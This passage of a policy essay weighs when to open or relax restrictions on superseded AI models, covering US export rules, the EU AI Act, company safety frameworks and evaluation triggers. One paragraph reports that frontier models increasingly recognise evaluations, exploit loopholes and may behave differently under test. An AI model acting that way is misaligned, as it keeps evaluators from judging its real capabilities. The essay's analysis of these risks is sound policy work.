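B is still above N, so it is not exempt. A company that relied on a loose summary of the rule might think B was exempt too, because B took fewer operations to train than the published model.

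Now suppose researchers publish a method that halves the computation needed for training. Recalculating N would give 1.5 × 10²⁶, and A would need a licence again. The rule prevents this, because N "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". N can still rise, so if somebody later publishes a model that would take 6 × 10²⁶ operations to match, B becomes exempt as well.

### Closed models built on open ones

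A company could also train an open-weight model further and keep the result closed. It needed no licence for the result if the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of N, whichever was higher. The 25% limit is the higher one only when N exceeds 10²⁶. The rule's introduction gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10²⁵, but the binding text in the control list gives 2.5 × 10²⁵.

In the example, 25% of N is 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to improve the foreign model could export its version freely. If it used 9 × 10²⁵, it would lose this exemption. The count would then include the original training, and the total of 4.9 × 10²⁶ would be well above N.

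This allowance was generous. Z.ai used further training alone to more than double GLM-5.2's score for building attacks, so a closed model within the allowance could be much more dangerous than the open model it came from.

### How a company could find out where it stood

An exporter could classify its own model using any published guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security or any published technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise, it could ask the Bureau to classify the model. ArentFox Schiff expected exporters to have trouble with the comparison to an open-weight model.

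Officials could probably have managed the benchmark part. CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has since ranked 35 models using 16 benchmarks and placed the open-weight DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the frontier. Turning such a ranking into a count of operations is harder, because someone has to decide which published method is the most efficient and estimate how it would perform in a training run that may never have happened. If the true figure in the example were 1.5 × 10²⁶, half the estimate of 3 × 10²⁶, A should have stayed under control.

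### Why the rule never took effect in practice

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would repeal the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), criticized the burden on American companies and the downgrading of dozens of countries to "second-tier status", but didn't mention the floating limit.

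A year later the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.

The Bureau seems to have formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports the repeal and an exemption for American companies in five countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a similar exemption in a chip rule that took effect on November 19, so the repeal was probably part of that rule. It isn't clear whether any separate control on model weights survives.

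### Problems with the design

The floating limit can be judged only as written. Its main weakness is that it measures the computation used to train a model instead of the model's ability. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the number of operations a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures. But it noted that developers of closed models had secret methods that got more capability from the same amount of computation.

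Those secret methods undermine the exemption. Suppose A's developer used methods twice as efficient as the best published ones. A's 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be equivalent to 4 × 10²⁶ with published methods, and A would be more capable than the foreign model. It would still be exempt, because 2 × 10²⁶ is less than N. The Bureau's formula could therefore exempt some closed models that were stronger than open ones, although the Bureau wanted to exempt weaker ones.

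For older models, the formula errs in the opposite direction. Training methods improve, so older models usually needed more operations to reach a given ability than new ones do. If B dates from two years earlier and its developer used wasteful methods, it could be weaker than the foreign model and still need a licence, even though the exemption is intended for models that have fallen behind.

Developers also keep their training totals secret, but officials can still estimate N from the published model's benchmark scores and the research literature. They do need the total for the closed model, which its developer knows. A cloud company that stores the weights for a customer might have to rely on the customer's figure.

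A single release anywhere in the world can raise N for everyone. That follows from the Bureau's reasoning, since a hostile group can download the foreign model regardless of American law. But because N depends on general benchmarks, a published model that is excellent at mathematics and programming could exempt a closed model that is much better at biology. The limit also doesn't account for how much each model costs to run.

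A better version of the rule would compare the two models directly on the dangerous tasks and ignore training operations. Officials would have to do more testing, and companies would lose some of the certainty that a numerical limit gives them.

### The older test of foreign availability

American export law already had a test for loosening controls on products that foreigners could get elsewhere. Congress wrote this test, known as foreign availability, into the Export Administration Act of 1979. The Act has since been replaced, but the Bureau's regulations still include the test.

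A company or trade association can submit evidence that foreign suppliers offer a comparable product. A technical advisory committee, made up of industry and government experts, can also certify this, and the Commerce Department can start an assessment itself. The Department then asks whether the foreign product is of comparable quality, whether the country in question can get it, and whether it can get enough to make the American control ineffective. Officials compare what the products do, how they work, how well they perform, how long they last, and any other feature relevant to the reason for the control.

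Even if the answer is yes, the President can keep the control in place on national security grounds while negotiating with the foreign suppliers' governments. The 1979 Act, as Congress later amended it, allowed six months for the talks and another twelve if they were making progress.

The government has used the test to relax controls on some important products. In July 1989 the Commerce Department found that the Soviet bloc could buy personal computers comparable to IBM's AT from other countries, and it relaxed the controls despite the Defense Department's objections. In 2015, after a petition from the semiconductor trade association SEMI, the Bureau found that China already had a domestic source of comparable plasma etching machines, which cut patterns into chips. The government dropped that control, then placed new controls on some advanced etching machines in 2023.

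The government could tighten the rules on machines again and still limit supply, because a factory that wants more machines has to buy them. A new control on a model's weights would do little about copies that had already gone abroad. This is a reason to require stronger evidence before lifting controls on a model than before lifting them on a machine.

The foreign availability procedure would have suited AI models better than the floating limit in one respect. Officials consider the reason for a control, so they could have compared models' bioweapons or hacking capabilities instead of their general ability. But the procedure applies only to controls legally classed as national security controls, and the Bureau placed model weights under "regional stability" and anti-terrorism controls, so a company could not have used the ordinary procedure to lift controls on an old model. The procedure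 is also slow because someone has to assemble evidence for each product, whereas the floating limit would have lifted controls on every qualifying model at once.

### Reassessment under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

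A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The threshold number of operations doesn't rise automatically, but the Commission has the power to change it as technology improves.

Six months after the Commission designates a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment. It has to give objective, detailed and new reasons, and if the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold without being designated can argue when it notifies the Commission that the model is an exception, but the Act gives it no equivalent right to request a reassessment every six months.

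The developer of an ageing model could have a good case, because the Commission considers a model's abilities and how many business customers and other users it has. Once a successor appears, the older model's relative ability and customer numbers both tend to fall. But a fall in registered users would be poor evidence that it is safe to publish the model's weights, since people who download them don't have to register with anyone.

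The Act already allows developers to publish models with systemic risk, so losing that status wouldn't lift any ban on publication. The developer would no longer have the extra testing and reporting duties, and could also avoid some documentation requirements if the model had a free and open-source licence. Publishing the model would then cost the developer less, whether or not the public already had an equivalent.

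### The White House testing framework

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that led to a framework for testing new models before release. The law firm Latham & Watkins stresses that the framework is voluntary and that developers don't need a licence or advance clearance. White House staff showed the framework to selected companies on August 4 but did not publish it.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. The government gets 30 days to review a model before release. During that time the developer limits its own employees' access, keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that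 officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. It isn't clear whether they have.

The framework relaxes because a model that is state of the art in January may not be by June. A developer that delayed a launch until its rivals had better models could fall outside the review. A company that published the weights of an old flagship model would probably fall outside it too, since the model would be neither closed nor among the best.

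The framework's limit can rise too early because it follows the state of the art, which a new closed model can change. The Diffusion Rule's limit would have risen only when somebody published the weights of a better model. A new closed model often takes the lead before open-weight models catch up with the previous leader, so a model could drop out of the framework months before the public could download anything as capable. Publishing its weights would be particularly dangerous during those months, but the framework would not call for a review.

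Outsiders may also be unable to tell when the limit has moved. The order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered, and the benchmarking behind the decision may be classified, as Fortune (2026) reported. A small company can't tell whether an old model is still covered if it doesn't know what the test measures or what score matters. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed hacking test could help attackers, but the government could publish a list of models that no longer need review without revealing the tests.

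### Clauses about rivals in safety frameworks

Several developers have written their own versions of a moving limit. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the level of risk in the world has changed, judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

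Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, which could apply even before a rival released its model if the rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the total risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework stated more vaguely that the company's adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

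Meta's 2025 framework put a model in the most serious risk category if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta had listed. A model can stop meeting that test when another company releases an equivalent, so the framework didn't need a separate clause about rivals. This wording makes it important to specify which rival models count, because a hosted model that monitors its users is a poor substitute for downloadable weights.

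The clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic apply to a rival's hosted models as well as its published ones. They could therefore justify removing some filters from an older hosted model, but they give much less support for publishing weights. They also allow a company to lower its safeguards when a rival releases something dangerous, but don't require it to review an old model's restrictions when a harmless-looking equivalent becomes free to download. For example, OpenAI's clause doesn't require it to reconsider the restrictions on GPT-4o, which has been weaker than the best open-weight models since the winter of 2024.

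## Choosing what should trigger each step

A developer that wants to revisit an old model's restrictions has to decide what will prompt the review. It could pick a date, or wait until people can download an equally capable model. It could also require a test showing that the model falls below an absolute level of danger, or evidence that defenders are ready for it. These triggers differ in cost, in how easily a company can game them, and in what happens when they prompt a review too early or too late.

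### A fixed date

Software companies have released products as open source on a timetable since the 1990s. The earliest notable case in *Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024) is Ghostscript, a program for displaying and printing documents. Its developer published each new version under a licence that barred others from distributing it commercially, then moved it to an open-source licence after about a year. He hoped exclusive sales in the meantime would pay for further work. A later owner dropped the delay because customers were paying to avoid the open-source licence's conditions, and the delay made little difference to them.

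The database company MariaDB wrote the Business Source License, a standard contract for making software open source after a set time. Under SPDX's *Business Source License 1.1*, each version becomes open source on a date the company names or on the fourth anniversary of its publication, whichever comes first. Of the 16 well-known projects that Schoen and colleagues list, half chose four years. The software company Sentry later wrote the Functional Source License (FSL), which has a two-year delay. According to the FSL website, four years is "too long".

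A date is easy to check because, once the company has set it, nobody has to run a test or interpret a result. For example, the monitoring site captnemo.in publishes a feed of software releases that have passed their opening date.

AI developers could usefully copy the rule that each version has its own opening date. The software company Materialize uses a bot to move the date forward every day, so its newest code is always four years from opening, but code it published in March 2024 still opens in March 2028. An AI company that promised to open "the model", without naming an exact file, could postpone the opening with every small update.

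The automatic conversion is much harder to copy. MariaDB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the source code is public from the start, so users already have the program when their rights change. The developer of a closed model has to upload the weights, and may not. When somebody asked Musk in February 2026 whether xAI would open Grok 3, he answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). A summary of a Reddit discussion, 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, described the model as unreleased a year after his original promise. That is weak evidence about Grok 3, but it shows how little users can do when a developer breaks a promise.

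The desktop software project KDE got stronger protection from Trolltech, whose Qt library it depended on. Their contract allowed a separate foundation to release Qt under a permissive licence if Trolltech largely stopped developing it for more than a year. An AI company could similarly give a custodian a model's weights and the right to publish them on a certain date unless a named reviewer objected, but the custodian's copy would be another target for thieves.

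Software delays also have a different purpose. They protect a company's sales, whereas delaying the release of an AI model's weights can keep a dangerous capability from the public. The two to four years common in software therefore don't show how long a model should stay closed. A date can also be far too late, and a company can technically meet it by publishing a less useful version, such as the base model without its later training.

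### A comparable open-weight model

Under this trigger, the developer has to measure uplift, which means finding out whether the old model, once altered, would beat the best public alternative on any harmful task. The AI company Thinking Machines made a similar comparison before it published the weights of its Inkling models in 2026. According to its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company ran its own tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, and four outside organisations looked for problems such as help with weapons and poor treatment of vulnerable users. The company also trained versions of the models that complied with harmful requests. These versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

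Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, since it handles images and sound and is easy to customise. Comparing models' scores could miss this. For example, an old closed model might be no better at fraud than a public one but much easier for a beginner to set up.

This is a lot of work for a model a company no longer sells. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies the computing cost of fine-tuning as a particular obstacle to testing many models. The developer would also have to repeat part of the work whenever a stronger open-weight model appeared.

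Whoever chooses the tasks and rival models can strongly influence the result. A developer that wants to publish its old model could train it half-heartedly or treat a narrow lead as a tie. One that wants to keep the model closed could train it heavily and compare it with a rival that was given no extra training. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss for relying on "a moving target" and the company's internal frameworks.

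An evaluator should also check how often the public model refuses harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the risky tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. Someone who can't fine-tune a model may get more harmful help from GLM-5.2 than from a slightly stronger old model that still refuses. For that person, comparing only capability would overstate the danger of publishing the old model.

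### An absolute limit on danger

A developer could instead open a model only if an altered copy stays below a fixed level of danger. NTIA described how the US government could prepare such limits. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, set a threshold for each, and list possible responses in advance. Indicators could be technical, such as how well AI agents can act on the world outside the computer, or social, such as how easily people can get the materials for an attack.

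A model's abilities don't shrink with age, so a model that passes this test at three years old would usually have passed it at launch, unless somebody has since found a better way to measure those abilities. An absolute limit is therefore more useful for blocking publication than for scheduling it.

Choosing the limit takes moral judgement as well as technical knowledge. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, argue that under the EU's AI Act a company's engineers and managers should not make that moral judgement on their own. Engineers in older industries can often look up an acceptable level in a standard that legislators have approved, but AI developers don't yet have such a standard.

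A regulator can keep testing costs down by asking for expensive tests only when they are likely to produce new information. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends that researchers record how effective and burdensome each test is, so that regulators can find less burdensome tests that work equally well. A developer could first give a non-refusing version of its old model many attempts at each dangerous task, and retrain it extensively only if it came within a wide margin of the limit.

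A developer can pass a capability test by not trying hard to bring out the model's abilities. Tse and colleagues also warn that frontier models increasingly recognise evaluations and exploit loopholes in them, so the model may behave differently during the test. This problem may be smaller for older models, which are generally less capable, but an evaluator would have to check. A capability limit can also keep a useful model closed long after others have published equivalents.

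### Evidence that defences are in place

Thinking Machines wants developers to consider whether society is ready for a model as well as whether the model is safe. At each step, it would choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports. Defenders would first get hosted access to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted groups could then fine-tune the model to build defensive tools, as the winners of a US government competition in automated cyber defence did with another model. Safety researchers would get deeper access, and the public would get monitored access before anyone published the weights.

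These steps don't automatically end in publication. Thinking Machines hasn't yet settled how to measure readiness or how much evidence should justify each step. A developer could measure readiness for hacking by the share of hospitals that install urgent patches within a week, and readiness for biological misuse by the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders. AI companies don't have most of this information, so a security agency or health regulator would have to collect it.

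Collecting the figures may be fairly cheap, but building the defences is not. A company could also choose a flattering measure. Project Glasswing, for example, looks much more successful when judged by the number of flaws it found than by the number marked as fixed.

Defenders' readiness is the trigger that comes closest to measuring whether a delay has achieved its purpose, but it can leave a model closed indefinitely. A hospital that can't afford new equipment still can't buy it when an AI company makes a model's release depend on the upgrade. Defenders may also need the model to prepare for its release, so a rule that withholds all access until they are ready would be self-defeating.

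### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 combines comparison with other models, absolute limits and evidence about defences, but has no calendar rule. Tse and colleagues recommend the heaviest checks, including an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release, for models that exceed the best closed ones. Models roughly level with the frontier would be subject to standard tests and shared safety guidance, while those well below it would need only a simplified evaluation.

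The threshold for unacceptable risk depends on four factors:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and whether anyone can supervise its use.
- **Threat sources:** who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with published tricks to groups with as much money and expertise as a developer.
- **Enabling capability:** the most dangerous things that a well-resourced group could make the model do.
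- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk a society can safely absorb. Suppose a model can help people break into hospital networks. If hospitals start installing patches in two days instead of two months, the same model could fall below the threshold. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge the four factors together, without a separate test for each.

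The result puts a model in one of three zones. A green model is safe enough to publish even if people remove its safeguards. A yellow one needs a more limited release, such as hosted access or downloads for approved users. A red one has crossed a limit, so the developer suspends its release and evaluates it again.

The framework covers models that approach or match the frontier in dangerous skills, so many superseded models may fall outside it, but its rule on repeating tests would be useful for them. Under this rule, developers should retest the affected parts of a model after a material change in training methods, tools or the form of release. Moving from hosted access to public weights is such a change, so a developer couldn't rely on test results from the model's hosted launch.

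The lighter checks need some care, because a model that is weak overall can still excel at one dangerous task. Tse and colleagues also call worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight releases, which is hard to reconcile with a simplified evaluation. A developer could resolve this by measuring how far the old model trails the frontier on each dangerous skill, and simplifying only the tests where it is clearly behind.

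Resilience is also hard to use as a trigger because published weights reach every country at once. A model that British hospitals can cope with may do serious damage in a country with fewer security staff. The framework also relies on an overall judgement without numbers, so outsiders would struggle to show that a developer had applied it badly.

### One flagship under four rules

Suppose a company launches a flagship model with strong hacking skills on January 1, 2027, and lets only registered organisations use it. The company is considering three steps: offering hosted access to everyone with hacking filters on, weakening the filters for verified businesses, and publishing the weights. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

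An open-weight model matches the flagship's general ability after 4 months and its hacking ability after 6 to 7 months, roughly the lags Epoch AI estimated in 2026. The company adds a 3-month margin before it publishes weights. Under the calendar rule, it takes all three steps after 12 months.

For the absolute test, suppose the flagship is below the company's danger limit with its filters on and above it with them off. For the defence rule, the company measures the share of power and water suppliers that install urgent patches within a week. It requires 50% for the first step, 70% for the second and 90% for the third, and suppliers reach those levels after 6, 12 and 18 months.

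| Trigger | Hosted access for everyone, with filters | Weaker filters for verified businesses | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2028 |
| Comparable open-weight model | May 1, 2027 | July 1 to August 1, 2027 | October 1 to November 1, 2027 |
| Absolute limit | January 1, 2027 | Not while the unfiltered model exceeds the limit | Not while an altered copy exceeds the limit |
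| Defences in place | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | July 1, 2028 |

The calendar rule works reasonably well here, because it publishes the weights only two or three months after the comparison rule would. But if open-weight models took 14 months to match the flagship's hacking ability, the calendar rule would publish the weights two months before any match and five months before the comparison rule would. If the match took only 2 months, the calendar rule would keep the weights closed for seven months longer than the comparison rule.

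The three-month allowance for headroom is rough and could easily be too short, as the jump in hacking ability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests. The company would do better to train the old model with current methods and measure the result.

The comparison dates are also based on the assumption that open-weight models have caught up in biology by November. If they haven't, the company could still take both hosted steps with the biology filters in place, but it should not release the weights.

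### Why publication needs stronger evidence

A company can accept weaker evidence for widening hosted access than for publishing weights, because it can withdraw hosted access later. Suppose that taking either step now, instead of eight months from now, brings $4 million in benefits if the model adds no danger, and that misuse costs $2 million a month if it does. The company notices the misuse of a hosted model after one month and stops it, so the loss is $2 million. If the company has published the weights, it can't stop the misuse, which continues for eight months until better public models make the weights irrelevant. The loss is then $16 million.

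If p is the chance that the company is wrong, the step is worth taking when:

(1 − p) × benefit > p × loss

The company could accept up to a 67% chance of being wrong about hosted access, but only a 20% chance for publishing. Both figures are invented, and publishing often has benefits that hosting lacks, which would raise the second. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the possible loss is so large that the acceptable chance of error would be close to zero.

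Different steps can have different triggers. A match in overall capability or a fixed date may be enough to widen hosted access with filters on. Relaxing a filter requires a match in the specific skill that filter covers. Before publishing the weights, the developer should also test altered copies of the model for every serious danger it can identify.

Hosted fine-tuning falls in between, because users can bring out more dangerous abilities but the provider can still revoke their access. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, recommends it as a stage before publication.

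The triggers can still conflict. In the example, the comparison rule allows publication in the autumn of 2027, but the absolute limit forbids it. The comparison rule could reasonably take precedence for hacking, because defenders already have to cope with an equally capable public model. The absolute limit should probably take precedence for pandemic risks, since even a small error in the comparison could be disastrous.

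### Who should certify a match

The developer knows its model best and can test it most cheaply, but it has a stake in the result because publishing the model may win customers and goodwill, and keeping it closed may protect sales. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta published its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. A company is also free to publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

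Outside testers can reduce this problem, as Thinking Machines showed with Inkling, but the company still made the final decision. An independent board would have more influence if the developer couldn't remove its members or stop it from publishing its findings. The board would also need full access to the weights, because it couldn't learn what an altered copy could do just by prompting the model.

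UK AISI and CAISI are well placed to measure the baseline because they already compare open-weight models with closed ones. These government institutes could publish the best open-weight scores for each dangerous skill every three months. A developer would then only have to test its own old model under the same conditions, and couldn't choose a rival model that made the comparison favorable.

This would require more staff and broader tests. UK AISI's published comparison covers only hacking, and NTIA wrote in 2024 that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Governments may also want their own country's models to spread, or a rival's to look weak. A result would be more convincing if institutes in two countries agreed on it.

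An institute can certify that two models are equally capable, but its measurements can't determine how much danger is acceptable. Legislators or a public standards body could set that level, and the developer could then decide whether to publish a model that meets it. The institute would need to report its uncertainty along with a score, so that a developer couldn't present two models as clearly equal when the evidence is doubtful.

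### What should pause a scheduled step

A company that announces a date or a test in advance also needs to say what would stop it. Good reasons for a pause include:

- A new training method makes the old model much better at a dangerous task.
- Testers find an attack on the old model that also works on the company's current products.
- The open-weight model in the comparison turns out to be less capable than its scores suggested.
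- Users of the hosted version cause a serious incident that the company's tests failed to predict.
- The company finds private information in the model's answers.

A pause should apply only to the steps that the problem affects. If a model can reveal private information but a filter reliably blocks it, that is a reason to delay publishing the weights, but not necessarily to delay wider hosted access. Evidence that the filters don't work would be a reason to delay both.

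A company could make a temporary pause permanent by renewing it repeatedly. To prevent this, it could limit each pause to 90 days and require new published evidence for each renewal. American export law had a similar safeguard, an 18-month limit on the President's talks with foreign suppliers' governments.

### Who has to justify a restriction

Supporters of open models think the burden of proof should fall mainly on those who want restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with more than 200 signatories, argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Open weights also let a business keep its data on its own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. The letter adds that closed models can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It accepts that developers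 lose control of published weights, but argues that this justifies better defences rather than a ban.

OpenAI and Google, which keep their flagship models closed, both signed the letter. Its signatories asked governments to avoid premature restrictions but didn't commit to opening anything themselves. NTIA similarly wrote that government restrictions on weights should require significant evidence of risk. A company could agree with that and still keep its own models closed.

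*Beyond the Binary* would require a developer to show credible evidence that people can manage the risks before it opens a model. It warns that waiting for clear proof of harm could be a serious mistake. The Centre for Future Generations' article *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. This could serve a hospital or university well, but every copy could leak.

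The case for caution is stronger for models that are ahead of what the public has. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* questions whether open weights are sustainable in the long run, but says an immediate ban is unnecessary. If closed models became safe and open ones dangerous, the closed models' lead of about six months would give people time to prepare. Publishing a flagship that was already weaker than public models wouldn't shorten that lead.

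An old flagship is also likely to lose much of its practical value while its developer waits to relax restrictions, because people seem to move to newer models quickly. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to *Beyond the Binary*. The old model stays valuable for longer to researchers studying that particular model.

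The burden of proof could reasonably shift as a model ages. While a model is ahead of the public alternatives, a developer that wants to publish it should have to show that publishing it is safe. Once an independent institute finds that open-weight models have caught up on the relevant dangerous tasks, a developer that still restricts access for safety reasons should have to name the remaining risk and say what evidence would change its mind. It could review that answer on a fixed date each year.

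This would require a company to explain a restriction, not to give away its property. The developer could still keep the weights closed to protect a trade secret, provided it said so. OpenAI, for example, could cite GPT-4o's sycophancy or its similarity to current products, but not general capability alone.
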